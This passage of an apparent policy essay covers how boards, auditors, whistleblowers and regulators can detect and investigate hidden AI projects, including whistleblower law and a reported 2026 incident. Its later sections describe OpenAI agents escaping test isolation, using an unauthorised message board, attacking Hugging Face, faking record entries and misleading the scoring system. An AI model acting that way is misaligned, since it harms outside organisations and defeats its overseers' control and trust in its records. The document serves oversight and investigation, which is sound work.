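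Most of the checking on internal projects need not delay anyone. If an auditor needs four hours to check each approval, a quarterly sample of 41 takes 164 hours, about a month's work for one person. Each project team might spend an hour answering questions. The main delay comes when a changed system needs new approval, and the company can limit that delay to the change. In the invented case, the engineers could have kept using their coding assistant with its January settings while the committee decided whether to let the assistant train models too.

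## Getting reports from employees who know

The people who work on an unregistered project know it exists, even though no audit sample can include it. Colleagues who assign its chips or approve its permissions may know something too. A company that wants to hear from them needs to understand how often such people come forward and what stops the rest.

### How often employees expose fraud

Since 1996, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has studied how workplace fraud comes to light. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so roughly 24% of the cases (0.43 × 0.55) came to light through an employee's tip. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third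 of the tips, but an agent that works only inside its developer has no customers who could report it.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds by more senior people lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners and executives.

ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had handled between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only finished investigations in which they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore leaves out undiscovered frauds and can't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet. All the cases were also frauds against the employer, so employees who reported them were helping the company. An employee who reports a hidden AI project may instead be accusing the company's leaders of something they did for its benefit.

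*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is a better guide to that situation. It examines frauds allegedly committed by large American companies, and the 2009 manuscript covers 216 cases from 1996 to 2004. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the exposure, which was not always the person who became famous for it. For example, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

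Employees exposed 17% of the alleged frauds, ahead of industry regulators and the media (13% each), auditors (10%) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The employees' share may be higher, because some could have secretly tipped off journalists. The companies settled without a verdict, so some of the cases may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

The same economists estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Together, the two figures suggest that employees expose about 6% of all frauds (0.17 × 0.33). This estimate is rough because the two studies define fraud slightly differently, but it is more sobering for a board than ACFE's 43%.

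### How the number of people who know affects the odds

Suppose *n* people know about a hidden project, and each has the same probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who know | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
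| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |

The middle column's support for the common view that big secrets don't last depends on a value of *p* that nobody has measured at an AI company. It also depends on people deciding independently whether to report, which they don't. Colleagues share a manager, hear the same lawyer's reassurance and notice what happened to the last person who complained. Each may also assume that somebody else will report the problem.

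Suppose instead that at half of all companies each person has a 2% chance of reporting, and at the other half everyone is too frightened to report. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a group of 200 falls from 87% to 49%. For a group of five, the chance barely changes, because a report was unlikely anyway. Judging the chance of a report by the number of people who know is therefore most misleading for large projects, where that number makes a report seem most likely.

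Volkswagen's emissions software shows that setting *p* at 1% can be far too optimistic. If 40 people had known about the software for nine years, a *p* of 1% would have made the chance of nobody telling a regulator less than 3% (0.99³⁶⁰). For an even chance of nobody telling, *p* would have to be about 0.2%. That is not an estimate for companies in general, since 40 is only the number of employees who deleted documents, and the case is famous partly because it lasted so long. Some of the engineers objected early on, but to supervisors who were in charge of the project. Those objections don't count as reports in this model, because a report has to reach someone who is willing to act.

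ACFE's data also give reason to doubt that each additional participant brings an independent chance of exposure. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more, but if the chances were independent, frauds with more perpetrators should come out sooner. Perpetrators have more to lose than witnesses do, so this is evidence about adding accomplices. Adding people who only see part of the project could still make exposure much more likely.

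AI agents reduce *n* by doing work that employees used to do. A research project with 30 staff might need only five once agents do the coding, run the experiments and write up the results. If each employee has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report falls from 26% to 5% over one year, and from 60% to 14% over three. The five who remain will probably be senior people with large shareholdings and a personal stake in the project, so *p* is likely to fall as well.

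A company can raise the chance of a report by letting more staff see the project register. Separation of duties already involves people outside the team, such as the engineer who assigns the chips and the accountant who pays for them, and the register would help them recognise an unlisted project. An infrastructure engineer may not know whether an agent is dangerous, but can easily see that the team running it isn't on the register. If 50 such people each had a 1% chance per year of reporting the omission, the yearly chance of a report on the five-person project would rise from 5% to 42%. Anthropic gives its unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which could have a similar effect if they read it with missing projects in mind.

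### Why people at AI companies stay silent

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, so a company that can threaten that equity has strong leverage over its staff. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the media covered the story.

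A promise not to disparage a company is different from a promise not to report it to its directors or a regulator, but few people with $2 million at stake would want to test the difference in court. An employee who saw only a 10% chance of losing the money would still face an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking up, with no financial gain to offset it. Terms like these are particularly damaging because they affect people who are leaving, who no longer have a job to lose and would otherwise be among the most likely to speak up.

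In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published what became known as the "right to warn" letter. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's office makes a similar complaint in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* about AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

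Employees also fear being fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues don't claim to know who is right, but they argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed.

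The record in other industries gives employees good reason to worry. Among the named employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly because they had exposed a fraud. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Many of the employees said they would not expose a fraud again.

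Some employees write to the board and never find out what became of their concerns, and outsiders may not find out either. The disputed 2023 staff letter to OpenAI's board about the Q* project may be an example. Helen Toner's and WilmerHale's statements about Altman's dismissal concern the directors' motives and don't establish whether employees sent a letter, what it contained or which directors read it. If OpenAI had had a reporting channel that issued dated receipts at the time, its records could have shown all three.

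OpenAI has since set up its anonymous hotline, and California law now requires large frontier developers to give at least some of their employees an anonymous internal reporting process.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whom it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. They can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate it.

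An engineer who builds agents for a hidden project may fall outside this definition, because someone else is responsible for the system's risks. It is unclear how a court would interpret the definition. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. This protection is of little use on a hidden project, because its managers have a strong reason to keep safety staff away.

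Earlier drafts of the California law offered broader protections. The California Senate's analysis of one draft described protections for employees generally, and the California Assembly's later analysis listed the removal of contractors among the changes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

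The engineer could also use Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee, in any industry, who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or a suitable person inside the company. SB 53 turned several of the developers' promises into legal duties, so breaking them is now a violation that any employee can report. LawAI's examples are making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework.

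How the engineer describes the problem can therefore decide whether the law applies. Saying only that an agent is dangerous may be unprotected, but saying that the company is using it extensively without the review promised in its published framework reports a violation. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that this is true, even if it proves mistaken. Reporting that the company left the agent out of its quarterly summary to the state would be harder, because the summaries are confidential and the engineer has probably never seen one. The published framework is a better basis for a report, since anyone can compare it with what the team is doing.

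Neither route covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses or to run safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. LawAI adds that organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation either. The outside researchers now working inside OpenAI would therefore have to rely on their contracts for protection if they found an undeclared system.

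New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees. It applies to reports of a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

| Who makes the report | A grave danger that breaks no law | A violation of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviewer, California | Protected if the danger meets SB 53's definition | Protected |
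| Engineer on the hidden team, California | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator, California | Not protected | Generally not protected |
| Employee or contractor, New York | Protected | Protected |

An employee can rarely calculate whether a new kind of agent could exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and LawAI worries that this will deter employees who are unsure from reporting. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes crimes that a model commits on a person's orders. If an executive directed a secret AI agent to carry out cyberattacks, an employee who reported the crime would be protected, but one who reported only the danger might not be.

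The burden of proof favours covered employees who sue over retaliation. According to the text published by FindLaw, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The employee can also ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues, and can recover legal fees. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can prove retaliation. However, objections about child safety, like those of the executive whom OpenAI dismissed, would rarely meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

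The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is half a percent of the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. A successful lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the employee has to bring it.

A report may also reach an agency that can do little with it. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and California's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that whoever receives a report also needs the expertise to understand it and test whether it is true. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. Europe has opened its own channel, and Transformer suggests that American insiders may take their concerns there if no expert alternative exists at home. Unlike SB 53, the EU's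 whistleblower directive also protects a whistleblower's family members. This could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

Congress has considered protecting AI whistleblowers nationwide. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has whistleblower provisions too. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

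Legal protection may not persuade many people to come forward. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection Congress gave employees after the Enron scandal changed how many frauds they exposed. Money did seem to matter. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A hidden agent project would rarely involve stolen public money, so this reward would seldom apply. A board could at least guarantee in writing that anyone who makes an honest report will keep their vested equity.

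### A channel that bypasses the accused

ACFE found that people who reported a fraud outside formal channels most often told their direct supervisor (32% of cases). On a hidden project, the supervisor is probably involved in hiding it. Under SB 53, a large developer must share anonymous reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report. That exclusion is valuable, but allies of the accused may still see the report, and the agent could keep running for up to three months before the report is shared.

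The Act asks only for a "reasonable" process, and LawAI notes that a company could satisfy itself that this means a channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Even Ilya Sutskever, himself a director, resorted to disappearing email for his memo about Altman. A board that wants reports about its own chief executive would need something sturdier:

1. The independent directors hire an outside firm to receive reports, and they control its contract and pay. The firm uses its own systems, so that executives can't read the access logs to see who has written in.
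2. The person making the report names anyone who must not see it. The firm also excludes everyone who works for those people. If the report names the chief executive, that rules out the heads of legal, security and personnel, and it goes straight to the independent directors.
3. Employees, former employees, contractors and outside evaluators can all use the channel. A wide pool also protects anonymity, because a company can more easily guess who wrote a report when only a few people were allowed to.
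4. The form asks what the person saw, on what date, and which log or document would confirm it. A separate box is for what other people told them. Sutskever's memo ran the two together, which made it much harder to use.
5. The firm issues a dated receipt and opens an anonymous mailbox for further questions. SB 53 already requires monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure.
6. The directors get the report within days, and a manager who hears a concern in person must pass it on just as fast.

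Anonymity protects employees least when few people know about a project, which is also when they need it most. If only five people know a fact, an executive who sees it in a report has a one-in-five chance of guessing the source, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them. The directors can protect the source by using the report only as a lead. For example, they might order an audit of ten projects, including the suspect one, and let the auditors find the same fact in the access logs.

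The channel should accept reports in several forms. Of the people in ACFE's study who used a formal reporting mechanism, 46% chose a web form, 34% email and 23% the telephone. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with such mechanisms and 17 months at those without, and the median losses were $100,000 and $150,000. These differences don't prove that hotlines work, since an organisation that has one probably has better auditors as well, but they are in the expected direction and a hotline costs little.

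A board can test its own channel more directly. Someone outside the company files an invented report that accuses a senior executive. Two directors, who keep the test secret, record how long the report takes to reach the board and whether the executive hears of it. A few successes prove little, because a channel that fails one time in five will still pass four tests in a row 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Eleven tests would reveal at least one failure in such a channel about 91% of the time. The directors must stop each test before anyone acts on the false accusation.

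A year without any reports at a company with thousands of staff should also raise suspicion. The company may have nothing to hide, or nobody may trust the reporting channel. An anonymous survey would help to show which is true by asking employees whether they know about the channel and whether they would use it to report an executive.

### False reports and real secrets

Most mistaken reports about hidden projects will probably come from honest people who lack some of the facts. For example, an engineer might notice an unfamiliar team using a large block of chips and find no entry for the project in the part of the register that staff can see. The project may be fully approved but listed in the restricted section. Someone with access to that section can check and tell the engineer that the oversight bodies know about the work, without revealing what it is.

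These checks are quick because the allegation is about records. At four hours each, 40 reports a year would take one person about a month. Accusations about someone's character or motives take far longer to resolve, and often can't be resolved. This is another reason the form should ask for accounts and dates.

Some people will use the channel to hurt a rival. The company can punish employees who knowingly file false reports, but it should not punish those who were mistaken, or the honest majority will stop reporting. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous process in "good faith", but protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" the report. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the retaliation section. The company can fix this by promising to protect everyone who reports in good faith.

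Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in an earlier version of their study, found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. Rewards for anonymous tips might still attract false claims, because submitting a web form is free, whereas a lawsuit costs money and a judge can dismiss it. A company that offered such rewards would need to confirm tips before paying for them.

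The accused also need protection. An early check of the logs can stay confidential so that a false report doesn't harm anyone's reputation. If the check supports the report, the accused should be able to respond before the board reaches a conclusion, a chance OpenAI's directors did not give Altman.

Companies reasonably worry that encouraging reports will encourage leaks, but a useful report needs very little secret material. It can identify a project by its code name, an account and a date, and omit the model's design, weights and test results, which investigators can examine on the company's own systems. California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the Attorney General's annual summary of them must be anonymised and must not compromise trade secrets.

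SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even in an emergency, which LawAI counts as a weakness. The restriction has some merit, because a journalist can't easily judge which technical details would help a thief, and a secret can't be recovered once it is published. But it is fair to employees only if the board and the regulator act on their reports. Google's staff took their complaints about Dragonfly to the press, and Dyck and colleagues found that the media exposed 13% of the frauds they studied, or 24% when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. If a company ignores internal reports, its secrets are likely to reach the press, because an employee who has already tried the board and the regulator has nobody else to tell.

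## Investigating a suspected hidden project

Directors who receive a credible report of a hidden project have to find out whether it is true, often with help from people who may be involved. Corporate law gives them little guidance on how to investigate, but it can make them personally liable if they ignore the report.

### What directors must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and agreed to pay about $250 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any such system, or by having one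 and consciously ignoring its warnings. In both cases, they breach the duty only if they know they are not doing their job, not if they are merely careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. It held that the managers' dealings with food inspectors did not show that the directors themselves were overseeing safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. A court could easily take the same view of model safety at a company that makes only AI.

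The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders alleged that its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the main claims against the directors proceed, and they later settled for $237.5 million. The second allegation matters more for a board that has been warned about an agent, because asking the chief executive for reassurance and doing nothing more would look much like what Boeing's directors allegedly did.

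In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the court held that officers have a duty of oversight too, normally limited to their own area. A head of infrastructure who notices a large block of unexplained chip use, knows that it is serious and tells nobody could therefore breach this duty. The court added that an officer might have to report a particularly egregious warning sign even if it falls outside their area.

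Shareholders rarely win these cases. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must allege specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question anyone under oath, and the Blue Bell and Boeing decisions only allowed claims to continue. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because the directors had responded to the warnings. A board that investigates badly will probably escape liability, so directors who want to know the truth will need to investigate more thoroughly than the law requires.

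Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risks, as opposed to breaches of the law. Directors might once have avoided liability for a project that broke only an internal policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework may also be breaking the law, so concealing the same project would give shareholders a stronger claim.

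A director who suspects a hidden project can start investigating without the support of a board majority. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position as a director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. The right covers documents and doesn't require employees to answer questions. A court may also restrict access to the company's legal advice once the director and the company are openly in dispute.

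### From a warning to a finding

Suppose the chief executive sponsors the hypothetical coding assistant that had become a research agent. An auditor has shown the independent directors the two messages in which the owner requested capacity for training experiments and confirmed that the agent only suggests edits.

The directors should preserve the evidence before the project team hears about the inquiry. Someone outside the team copies the logs, messages, register entries and agent settings, and turns off automatic deletion. A lawyer waits until this is done before sending staff the written order to keep everything. At Volkswagen, staff were warned before the evidence was secured, and they responded by deleting files.

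Agents can damage the records as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and found faked entries in roughly 7% of them. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the records afterwards. But OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them, so the investigators could not rule out deletions. Investigators should keep their copies where neither the project's staff nor its agents can write to them, and should hash every file when they copy it.

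The independent directors should next appoint investigators who do not report to anyone under suspicion. They should hire a law firm that does no other significant work for the company or its executives, along with technical experts who can read the logs. Friendship can compromise independence as much as money can. In *Marchand*, the court doubted that one director could judge the chief executive impartially because he owed his career to the chief executive's family. Many directors of a founder-led AI company will have similar ties.

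The written instructions should let investigators examine the whole life of the project and follow the evidence to other projects. If the instructions are too narrow, the report can be accurate and still miss the main question. If the executives choose the dates and the questions, the directors won't know what the investigation left out.

The developer has to restrict the project, preferably within hours. In the example, the security team would save the agent's memory and settings, then restore the permissions that the safety committee approved in January. Switching everything off at once could destroy evidence held only in the running system, but if the agent may be doing harm, stopping it comes first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sensible default that the company adopted after the July attack. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts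 must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Restricting a model can also hinder an investigation. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack, so the outside investigators could not question it or reproduce its behaviour. Keeping a sealed copy that they can run on isolated machines, with someone outside the project controlling access, would avoid this.

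Then the investigators look for firsthand evidence on each part of the allegation.

| Question | Best evidence | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| What was running? | Settings and logs copied directly from the system | A demonstration version, or logs that the agent could edit |
| Who had a right to know? | The law or policy in force on that date, and directors' written requests | A later version of the policy |
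| What did the oversight body receive? | That body's own copy of the form, slides or minutes | The project team's copy |
| Who knew that the description was wrong? | Complete message threads, and interviews with both sender and recipient | Selected screenshots, or an email that someone was copied into but never opened |
| Did anyone leave the fact out deliberately? | Earlier drafts that included it, or an instruction to remove it | A motive guessed from who benefited |

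Drafts are especially worth checking. If a sentence saying that the agent can launch training runs appears in an early draft of a board paper but not in the final version, the file's history will show who deleted it and when. That person may have been shortening the paper, but investigators can now ask about a specific edit.

Investigators should start by interviewing people who have little to hide, such as the engineers who granted the permissions, and should see each person alone. The lawyers must explain that they represent the company, which may pass on what employees tell them. An employee who learns this afterwards will feel tricked, and others will stop talking.

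The investigators should then show the owner and the chief executive the specific allegations and the documents, and give them enough time to answer. They should leave out anything that would identify the employee who reported the concern. OpenAI's board skipped this step when it hurriedly removed Sam Altman in 2023. Interviewing the accused too early gives them time to agree on a story, but if the interviews come last, the directors may already have made up their minds. A good compromise is to ask open questions first and show the documents later. If the owner says that an assistant filled in the July form, the investigators can check whose account submitted it.

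The directors should avoid counting the same evidence twice when they decide. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the owner lied, or odds of 1 to 4. They judge the July form to be six times as likely if the owner lied as if someone renewed it without thinking, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. If they then treat a colleague's email about the same form as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise to 36 to 4, or 90%, even though they learned nothing new from the email.

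The directors can act on the project before settling the question of intent. The agent has permissions that nobody approved, which is reason enough to keep it restricted and correct the register. Dismissing the owner or the chief executive for deception requires a finding that the person knew the description was false. If the board combines the two decisions, it will either leave a dangerous system running while lawyers argue about intent or be pushed into an accusation it can't support.

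The developer should notify regulators before the final report is finished, because incident-reporting deadlines may already be running. On the first day, outside counsel should check which duties apply and whether any earlier summary sent to a state was wrong. A short notice can separate established facts from open questions and give a date for the next update. Nobody under suspicion should draft it, because a false notice would conceal the project further.

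### Whether the board can act on its finding

Directors can reach the right conclusion and still lack the power to enforce it. Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, describes an unusual division of that power. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

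If one of the founders hid a project, the directors chosen by the trust could outvote the others and remove that founder from an executive post. Public shareholders could do very little, because the founders' voting power lasts until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. At least five would have to leave before it ended, so a dismissed founder's allies could keep control of most shareholder votes.

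This arrangement is better for an investigation than one in which the founders elect the whole board, but it depends on the trustees. They need to learn of the project, mostly from a company whose executives may be hiding it, and then be willing to support directors against its founders. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so a director starting an inquiry would want legal advice on who can amend it and how quickly.

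Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of its business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them. Shopifreaks (2026), relaying a report in Politico, describes a binding agreement with California's Attorney General that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop a release.

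The Foundation could formally overrule a company board that refused to act, but when OpenAI adopted the structure, Altman and most of the other directors sat on both boards, so they would have been reviewing their own decision. The power to stop a release also does little about an agent the company never plans to release. For such a project, the committee would have to rely on OpenAI's own rules on models in development, or on the Foundation's power to replace directors.

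The legal power to remove an executive may not be enough at either company. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt brought him back. Before removing an executive, a board should have a successor ready and evidence it can show employees. It could also start with a smaller step, such as taking the project away from its sponsor during the inquiry.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

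The attack on Hugging Face led to the most detailed outside inquiry so far into what agents did inside an AI company. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page report, while METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

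Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They talked to nine researchers in some depth and received more than 70,000 messages and files, plus the 1,300 records, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

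Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents wanted to cheat on their assigned tasks and seemed to be looking for information about how the automatic scoring worked. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. Agents also put a great deal of effort into misleading the scoring system. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

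One of their checks would be useful in any investigation. To see whether OpenAI had supplied the relevant records, they drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This is a form of reconciliation, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check was better at detecting accidental gaps than deliberate ones.

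The inquiry's members reported other limits. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt estimated that this model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents used in the inquiry were often unreliable, and their work was hard to check.

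OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published analysis. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. An investigator who needs the company's permission for the next inquiry can't be as independent as one with a legal right to the records.

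The agreed scope is the largest limitation for someone investigating concealment. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The inquiry did not cover the signs that appeared in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not which managers knew about the problem, when they knew or whom they told.

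OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Even so, the public account of what OpenAI's managers knew comes largely from the company itself.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, tried to get a fuller account by subpoena on 30 September, and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The suit relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless a court counted a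 very large number of violations.

According to California, OpenAI admitted to the state Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

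The two numbers may not count the same thing, so the difference of more than 50 may not mean that incidents were hidden. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, as several intrusions or as the actions of 700 agents. If each of the 27 public entries covered three incidents on average, they would already describe 81. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the AI industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that an AI's developers did not intend. The lack of a standard makes a mismatch more plausible, although a company that benefits from vague counting could have adopted its own definition.

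The organisations affected may also have known about some of the incidents missing from the public count. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reported that OpenAI had warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. To resolve the question, a list would need to give the date of each incident, the model, the system affected, when OpenAI found out and whom it told. The state could then match the public entries to the list and ask about the incidents that were not public.

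OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other companies' problems may show that the technology is hard to control, but they don't explain the difference between 27 and 80 or what OpenAI gave the state. Bonta's defence of the suit in his newsletter was the latest development when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) appeared on 23 November, and no court had yet tested the allegations.

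How OpenAI learned of the attack is disputed. The state alleges that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face informed it days later. OpenAI has published a different account, in which its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day, then notified the company. Hugging Face had announced a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI's alert log and the first messages between the two companies should show who told whom. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, from 11 to 13 July.

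Stricter disclosure rules alone would not have stopped the agents' attack on Hugging Face, because people can't report what they don't know. OpenAI had not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

But OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what this meant. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, but ignoring a warning is a very different failure from missing one. An investigator would need the May team's messages to find out who received the warning and whether anyone decided not to pass it on.

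Another episode comes closer to concealment. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public that its agents had written to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a dormant German wiki. TechRadar, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leaders had kept the episode hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already disclosed. The company did not say when it had learned of the episode, according to Fortune (2026), and it denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

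| What allegedly went wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the company noticed | The attack on Hugging Face while it was under way | Monitoring every test |
| Staff noticed, but the responsible leaders did not understand | The signs in late May | A duty to escalate, and authority to stop the test |
| The company knew but did not tell the public | The wiki episode | A clear rule on what to disclose and when |
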